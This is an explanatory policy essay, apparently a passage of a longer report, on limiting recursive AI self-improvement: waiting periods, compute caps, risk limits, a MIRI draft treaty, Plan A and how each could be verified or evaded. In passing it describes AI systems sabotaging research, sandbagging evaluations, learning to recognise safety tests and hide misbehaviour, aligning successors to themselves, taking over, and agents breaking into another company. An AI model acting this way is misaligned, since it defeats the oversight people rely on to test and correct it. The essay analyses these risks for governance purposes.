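The bill also has to become law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass, and he thinks Republicans are unlikely to supply enough votes to override it. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful, and believes Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing.

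### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Amodei's speed limit is mainly a waiting period. A company that trained a frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait before using it to improve future models. Parekh believes Amodei is the first head of a frontier AI company to propose a government speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days for the law, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). During those 14 days, the company can still use the model for safety and security work. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model from November until January at the earliest and is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing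 the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

At today's pace, a short wait changes little. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model that is 14 days behind the newest has a time horizon about 8% shorter, and one that is 60 to 90 days behind has a time horizon 32% to 43% shorter. Researchers can also keep using older models while they wait.

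The wait matters much more if AIs begin to build their successors without human help. Suppose each model needs a certain number of days to build the next one and cannot start until its waiting period ends. The table shows how many generations of models this would produce in a year.

| Time needed to build the next model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
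| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| 1 day | 365 | 24 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

A 90-day wait between AI generations allows about four generations a year however fast the AIs work, while a 14-day wait allows up to 26. The extra weeks would give people time to test each generation before it helped to design another. But the wait doesn't limit how much more capable each generation can be than the last, so four very large jumps could still be dangerous.

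Some people doubt that self-improvement will take off at all. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complaining that the big AI companies were "jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". If he is right, development will stay near the top row of the table and the limit will hold it back relatively little. The limit is therefore easier to justify than a general slowdown for anyone unsure how fast AI will progress.

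The AI Futures Project proposes a stricter version, in which companies could not use a model to do or assist AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. On METR's trend, a nine-month-old model would have a time horizon 82% shorter than the newest model's. The public would probably get new models before companies could use them for research, whereas companies now use them first. It would also take longer before an AI capable of sabotaging research could align its successor to itself instead of to people.

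The SAFE draft would let CAISI require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs they use to develop frontier models, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. The draft doesn't set a rate, so the effect of a limit on capability growth would depend on the rate officials chose and how well they could measure it.

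California may act sooner than Congress. On 7 December state lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes how the package might conflict with another federal draft, which would override state rules on AI development for three years. Congress has not formally taken up that draft.

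### How a company could obey the limit and defeat its purpose

To enforce a waiting period, officials must decide which models are significantly more capable, when each one finished training, and which work counts as AI research. A company that wanted to keep racing could exploit all three decisions.

If the wait applies only when a model is at least 10% better than the one before it, a company could train ten models in a row, each 9% better than the last, and end up with one 137% better without waiting. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its waiting period. A company might also declare a model finished early to start the waiting period, then keep improving it and call the work maintenance. The waiting period should therefore restart after any substantial further training.

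The exemption for safety work is harder to police, because a company could call an experiment safety work and then use the results to make its next model more capable. The AI Futures Project would like exemptions for safety research, testing and monitoring, but would drop them if they made the rule too easy to evade.

Limiting the growth of capabilities also requires a way to measure them. The project suggests a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many tests. It would add private tests so that companies could not train for them. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is useful for comparing models early in training, but it would probably miss many skills they gain later by practicing tasks.

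Companies might also deliberately train a model to do badly so that it appeared to be below the limit. Evaluators could give the model a little training on AI research tasks and see whether its scores suddenly jumped. A jump would suggest that the model had been hiding an ability. AI auditors could also search the company's research records for signs of training to underperform. The project thinks these methods would probably catch this cheating, though they would be less reliable if the model itself were trying to defeat them.

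Amodei's fifth principle also needs a measure of safety, which is the weaker of the two measures. A company that can train a stronger model only after its safety scores improve has a strong incentive to raise them. If it trains models against the safety tests, they could learn to recognise the tests or to hide misbehaviour, and the company could then proceed with a more dangerous model than before.

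### Limits on computing power

A cap on training compute is easier to check than a cap on capability, because a large training run needs many chips for weeks or months. But a fixed cap limits capability less as training methods improve. Suppose training compute quadruples every year, and better methods make the same amount of compute three times as useful. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year. Freezing the size of training runs would reduce that growth to threefold, or from about 3.6 doublings a year to 1.6. If AI sped up the search for better methods, the cap would slow progress less.

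The AI Futures Project would instead control how companies divide their computing power. Companies might have to use at least 70% of it to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The project assumes that the safety research would also advance capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would. A company that had been devoting half its computing power to development would then have the equivalent of 10%, a fifth as much. Progress would probably fall by less than that, because the company would give up its least promising experiments first.

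An auditor would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the project would adopt an idea from Evan Hubinger and make companies publish the results and most of the code from their safety share. A company that secretly used that share for capabilities would pay for all of the work and then have to give the benefits to its rivals. The project would start the share at about 5%, low enough to be acceptable even if companies in effect spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it once the arrangement was producing safety progress without too much capability progress. Too much openness could make the safety work less relevant, because companies might keep their best code and methods out of it, so auditors could let researchers withhold some details.

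Companies could still evade the requirement to reserve a share of their computing power for customers. An outside firm could buy time on a company's model, use it to produce training data and sell the data back to the company. The project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. If the required share rose to 100%, no computing power would be left for training, and the rule would become a pause on new frontier models. People could still make existing models more efficient, and a company that expected the pause might stockpile training data.

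One disadvantage of fixed shares is that they gain most of their extra time while AI is still relatively weak. The project would prefer to gain it later, when the danger is greater and stronger AIs can help with safety research. The nine-month rule comes closer to this because it slows progress less at first and more as AIs take over research.

### A limit on risk itself

All these rules limit something that is easier to measure than danger. The AI Futures Project would ideally limit danger directly. Several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the coming months, and the government would combine their estimates. A company whose estimated risk exceeded the limit would have to become safer or slow down. It could, for example, withdraw a model caught sabotaging research, or agree with its rivals to use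 safer methods even if they were ten times less efficient.

As an example, the project suggests a risk limit of roughly 1% a month for each company. It assumes a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if the United States develops AI at full speed, and that regulation could lower this to about 40% without letting China get ahead. By comparison, American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

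Even 1% a month may be too high for the project's target. If three companies each ran that risk independently, the total would reach 40% after 17 months and about 60% after 30. To stay at 40% over 30 months, the limit would have to be closer to 0.6%. The project did not intend its numbers to be exact, but they show that a monthly limit can seem strict while allowing a very high total risk.

The assessors would also have to be right, and experts' estimates of extinction risk already differ by more than a factor of a hundred. Companies would pressure any assessor who threatened to stop them, and a government could punish a company it disliked by choosing assessors who would fail it. A simple rule about computing power would be harder to abuse, because outsiders could check whether it applied to every company.

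### Banning superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the strictest American proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the act would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

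A ban on superintelligence has to cover some systems that are not yet superintelligent, because nobody can safely build one to test whether the law covers it. The list of precursor traits is therefore the most important part of the bill. A list that is too broad would ban useful products that pose no threat to humanity, which is Reason's complaint, while one that is too narrow might let a company go from a permitted AI system to a lethal one in a single training run.

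A ban would do the most to reduce extinction risk in the country that adopted it, if the government could enforce it, but it would also give up the most benefits. Fist and Khan cite a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow dangerous research but also take computing power away from the economy and attempts to solve social problems. They fear that frightened politicians will adopt crude measures like this in an emergency unless the government prepares better ones now.

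### Too strict or too mild

The longer a measure delays the benefits of AI, the more it must reduce the risk of extinction to be justified. The table gives the smallest reduction that would justify each of several delays. As before, it counts only people alive today and assumes that AI would otherwise prevent every death.

| Delay | Reduction needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 30 days, for a safety test | 0.06 |
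| Six weeks, the least that Anthropic has put off its next training run | 0.09 |
| One year | 0.75 |
| 20 years, for a long ban | 15 |

If AI would prevent only one death in ten, the figures are ten times smaller. On the table's assumptions, someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% risk could support the 30-day test if it removed about a sixth of that risk, but would have to reject the one-year delay. Geoffrey Irving, who puts the risk at about 50%, could support the one-year delay if it removed 1/67 of that risk.

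Fist and Khan argue that a limit on automated research needn't slow innovation as a whole. Companies could move people and computers to deploying their existing AI more widely and building specialised tools such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. This would preserve many of the benefits of present models, but it would not provide cures that only a much more capable model could find.

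The rules might also protect the largest companies from competition. A company worth a trillion dollars can afford lawyers, auditors and months of testing more easily than a new one. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte says the original FRONTIER Act avoids this by concentrating on developers that spend heavily on AI research. Lawfare reports that startups deny such exemptions spare them the cost of compliance. Rules that divide up computing power have another drawback, because a company with three times its rival's computing power would still have three times as much for research.

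People who think extinction is likely have the opposite complaint. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that states should be free to set stricter rules and that companies should remain liable for the harm they cause. But *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls even the best practice that Anthropic hopes others will copy "woefully inadequate". He thinks Amodei asserts without argument that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risk very small. If Mowshowitz is right, a 90-day wait between generations would mainly postpone the catastrophe.

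Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about how urgent strict limits are. Some clearly favour aggressive pacing today, while others think it would be neutral or only slightly good. But the members are confident that it should begin once companies would rather lose all their human programmers than stop using AI. Their median estimates for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They all want the government to start testing moderate limits immediately, so that it knows how to enforce stricter ones.

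The project accepts a 40% risk in its example because one country acting alone can gain only limited time. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. That is longer than the four to eight months by which China trails, because Chinese companies would have no new American models to learn from. Domestic rules could therefore gain about a year at most, unless China adopted similar ones. The project thinks an international agreement could gain several years, and possibly decades.

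## An international halt and how it would be verified

Domestic rules could gain the United States about a year before China caught up. People who think extinction is likely want far more time, and they want every country to stop, because a superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere. In November 2025, researchers at MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wrote a draft treaty for such a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimated that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

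The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and probably kept many countries from building nuclear weapons, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have them anyway. The world has survived those four failures, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it would not survive one failure to stop someone from building a superintelligence.

People who are less pessimistic about superintelligence have less need for a treaty that covers everyone. Suppose ten developers would each build a superintelligence, and a treaty stops nine of them. If each superintelligence had an independent 5% chance of killing everyone, the treaty would cut the total risk from 40% to 5%. If each had a 90% chance, the risk would fall only from nearly 100% to 90%.

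### The draft agreement

The draft would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The researchers measure computing power in H100s, Nvidia chips that can each do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in training. One H100 would take 32 years to reach the limit, a thousand would take 12 days, and a data centre with 100,000 would take less than three hours. The limit is a tenth of the European Union's threshold for "systemic risk", and the Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the limit to train its V3 model. The researchers set it low because nobody knows how much computing power would be dangerous.

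Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need permission. A developer would have to show officials its code and data and use only approved techniques, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, including those that exceeded the limit, but nobody could retrain them with more than 10²³ operations. The treaty's technical body could exempt things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

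Governments can't enforce these limits unless they know where the chips are. The draft would therefore require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a registered and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, which have about the same computing power as seven of Nvidia's newer B200s, cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. A hidden cluster of that size would need two years to reach the limit. Countries would have 120 days to register their clusters, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

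The draft would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, allows training across scattered sites, or improves AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. American and Chinese officials would interview AI researchers and track where they worked. The draft estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

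The United States and China would run the agreement through a council in which each had a veto. Other countries would have a strong reason to join, because members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. If any country or group tried to build a superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage the project and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A member could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large AI clusters.

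The halt would have no fixed end. Conditions for lifting it might include several years of success in solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. An internationally monitored project would then proceed cautiously. The researchers think reaching that point could take decades.

### Four ways governments could respond

Barnett and Scher (2025), who later co-wrote the draft, compare a halt with three alternatives in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They favour the halt, in which countries build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous AI work, and later use it. In the first alternative, the American government races to build advanced AI and take control of AI development worldwide. In the second, governments mostly leave companies alone. In the third, countries hold each other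 back by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. The table gives their ratings of the risks.

| Scenario | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

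These ratings are the judgements of two people whose institute wants a halt. Their "low" rating for the risk of war seems optimistic, since enforcing a halt might require air strikes. The off switch is much easier to support than the halt itself, because one only has to believe that governments may someday want to stop AI development and should be able to. That is close to what the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for.

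Threats of sabotage require less cooperation than a treaty, but they work only if countries can see how far their rivals' AI projects have got and can damage them. AI companies would need security strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough to let in a rival government's spies. This balance might not last, because projects would be harder to see and sabotage if training no longer required thousands of chips in one place.

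### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, also relies on a deal between the United States and China. The AI Futures Project calls the plan a recommendation rather than a prediction.

As *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* explains, the countries would first declare their computing power and pause all new training runs. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the plan, describes the next steps. In the early 2030s, companies would start training stronger models again, under a capability limit that both governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s, they would stop at AIs about as capable as the best human experts, keep them in secure data centres, and use vast numbers of them to work on alignment. If alignment remained unsolved, the pause could continue.

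MIRI's draft would forbid people to share dangerous findings, while Plan A would make companies publish nearly all their findings. Publishing findings would help outsiders find mistakes, but also help anyone training a model in secret. Helping secret training is more dangerous under a halt, where legal models stop improving, than under Plan A, where they keep improving.

Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons not to wait much longer than a decade or two. Arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted decades, but the last one expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Better technology would also make cheating easier over time. Waiting would also prolong the world's exposure to other dangers, such as nuclear war.

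The project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the chance of a total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. For comparison, the project's example for domestic rules assumed a 75% chance of an AI takeover at full speed and about 40% with good American regulation. The project estimates only a 5–20% chance that Plan A, or something like it, will happen.

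### What inspectors could see

Inspectors would have to check that owners were using their registered chips as they said and that nobody was hiding unregistered ones. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that developers' own reports cannot replace outside checks.

Advanced chips are easy to track at the factory because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. But China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access there too.

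Large data centres are also hard to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the most powerful one in March 2025, Colossus in Tennessee, used about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households use. Satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat of such a site. A government might disguise one as an aluminium smelter, which uses a similar amount of power, so inspectors might have to visit smelters.

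The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the draft's limit and by when its authors expect governments to have found them.

| Power of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Found by | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sometimes |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | No |
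| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | No |

To find the smaller clusters, governments would rely on sales records, inspections and informants. A hundred H100s use about 70 kilowatts, less than a typical supermarket, and the draft concedes that clusters below that size may be quite difficult to find. It also estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Once inspectors have found a cluster, they need to know what it is doing. Training usually requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slower cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Plan A estimates that the necessary equipment would cost less than $10 billion at first and add 0.1–1% to the cost of each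 new data centre.

### Cheating

Even very good tracking could miss a lot of chips. Plan A estimates that 98.5% of them would be found. If the world had chips equal to 20 million H100s, the missing 1.5% would equal 300,000, enough to reach MIRI's limit in under an hour if someone could use them together. Plan A calculates that a secret project of that size would still need more than a decade to reach rapid recursive self-improvement, and this is another reason it argues against the deal taking much longer.

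An insider might also reveal a hidden project. The draft would offer asylum to informants and their families. If 500 people worked on the project and each had a one-in-1,000 chance of reporting it in any year, the chance that nobody reported it within ten years would be less than 1%. But a government would choose loyal people and watch them closely, and it would need fewer of them as AIs take over research.

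The inspection rule in MIRI's draft is weakest between the United States and China, where trust matters most. Members could demand to inspect a suspicious site within 24 hours, but only if the whole council agreed. The council would initially consist of those two countries, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. A refusal would look suspicious, though, and both countries would still have their spies and satellites.

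### How better methods wear down the limit

Satellites can't detect better algorithms, which reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability. The draft cites an estimate that the computing power needed falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a fixed limit on computing power would allow more capable models each year.

Let D be the number of operations needed to train a dangerous model with today's methods, L the legal limit, and a the factor by which methods improve each year. The dangerous model becomes legal after

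ln(D/L) / ln(a)

years. Suppose D is 10²⁷, a thousand times the draft's limit. The table shows when the model would fit under that limit, and when it would need only 10²² operations. Sixteen H100s could do that many in a week, and nobody would have to report it.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Years until the model is legal | Years until nobody has to report it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6 | 10 |
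| 1.5 times | 17 | 28 |
| 1.2 times | 38 | 63 |

Officials could lower the limits as methods improved, but then they would have to find smaller clusters. If methods improved threefold each year, the largest cluster that could safely go unmonitored would shrink from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers. The draft says that this is probably impossible and that it would be wrong in any case.

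Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed for the same performance by a factor of about seven, a gain equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another jump like that could make the limits obsolete before officials noticed.

This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. The rest of the treaty depends on the research restrictions, but they are the hardest part to verify, because a small group working on a new approach might need only ordinary computers.

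AI has made this problem worse since MIRI's researchers wrote the draft. They assumed that people could keep using existing models because, as of August 2025, those models didn't seem able to speed up AI research very much. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that newer models can. Under a halt, someone could use a legal model on registered chips to look for better algorithms, and inspectors who checked only for training would miss it. The researchers foresaw this and warned that checking what people use AIs for would be more intrusive and might become impossible.

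### If the deal collapsed

Under Plan A, the world would keep building data centres during the slowdown. If the deal failed, countries could resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that this matters less to people who already think extinction is very likely. If the risk is 99% anyway, a faster race can hardly raise it. But if the risk would otherwise be 10%, partly because a shortage of computing power would keep AI from improving itself very fast, a failed deal could greatly increase that risk.

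If the risk of extinction is 75% without a deal, 15% if a deal holds and 90% if it collapses, the deal is worth trying unless its chance of collapsing is above 80%. If the three risks are instead 10%, 2% and 40%, the deal is worth trying only if that chance is below about 21%. All six risk figures except the 75% and the 15% are invented. So moderates, who think the risk without a deal is lower, have more reason than pessimists to worry about whether an agreement will last.

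The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the data centres its rival had built since the deal. They might use remote kill switches. Or the United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without attacking the other's homeland.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that this treats other countries as convenient locations, and that vulnerable data centres could tempt a country to strike first or react to a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that can survive an attack, and these data centres could not. Friedman overstates the advantage of striking first, because a country that lost its own data centres could still destroy its rival's, but the danger of a false alarm is harder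 to answer.

MIRI's draft deals with the same problem by letting the council limit how many chips the world produces. This would leave less computing power for a later race, but also less for useful purposes in the meantime.

### Coercion, lost benefits and the missing test

A halt would give governments broad powers to watch researchers, decide what scientists may publish and control large collections of chips. The draft argues that the present course is more dangerous for freedom, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. It also notes that governments already inspect nuclear plants and keep some nuclear research secret. The argument about freedom is strong if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, people would be accepting the controls now to prevent a concentration of power that might never have happened.

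Military enforcement is a more serious problem. The paper cites the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but China has nuclear weapons and could strike back. A country could also attack based on its own reading of the evidence, and the council would review the attack only afterwards. Since the United States and China would both have vetoes, neither could expect the council to condemn its own strikes. The paper says force should be a last resort and argues that spelling out the threat would make it less likely to be carried out.

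The loss of AI's benefits is a stronger objection to a long halt than to Plan A. If AI would prevent every death, as assumed earlier, a ten-year delay must lower the risk of extinction by 7.5 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today, half the reduction a 20-year halt would need. Kokotajlo's estimates imply a far larger reduction. Plan A would also give up fewer benefits, because its expert-level AIs could work on medicine during the pause. Astral Codex Ten suggests they might cure cancer by 2035.

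MIRI's researchers answer that people could still use today's AI and develop specialised tools. They add that other industries take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times smaller than a 10% chance of extinction. That is a good argument for strict rules, but it doesn't show that a halt of several decades is better than a shorter one. The researchers accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but want an agreement that could last longer in case five years is not enough.

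The halt might also last too long because nobody has an agreed test for a safe superintelligence. The draft leaves open the exact conditions for lifting it. Both the United States and China would have to approve lifting the halt, so either could prolong it for reasons unrelated to safety, such as fear that the other would benefit more from ending it. The council would review the halt every three years, but a review can't force a decision.

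Plan A has a similar gap. One critic of the AI Futures Project complains that the plan explains in detail how to make computing power visible to governments but includes no procedures for making decisions. The two countries would have to agree on when to raise the limit on capability, and each would have some reason to prefer the moment that suited its own companies. Agreeing on the tests before anyone knows who will pass them first would partly address this.

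### Where diplomacy stands

On 25 September 2026, at the end of a visit to Washington by China's leader, Xi Jinping, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

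If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, US officials could use the channel to explain that their government had not ordered an attack. But *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes the summit as producing few breakthroughs.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). Neither government included this agreement in a written statement after the talks.

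None of this limits training or lets anyone inspect a data centre. MIRI's researchers sketch a six-stage path to their treaty. In the second stage, the two countries would set up secure communication channels, tell each other where their data centres are, and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits in the third stage and adopt the treaty in the fourth.

Smaller steps may be possible sooner. IFP, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, wants the American government to use the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement. Friedman thinks Plan A is politically unrealistic, but that the two countries could feasibly notify each other of important developments, test models for the same catastrophic abilities and allow some access to civilian data centres. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to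 match it.

Preparation matters because political support for a halt could come before the monitoring technology is ready. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology for Plan A would take one to two years to prepare. The AI Futures Project warns that if governments wanted to stop before then, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time, including those that run the models people already use.
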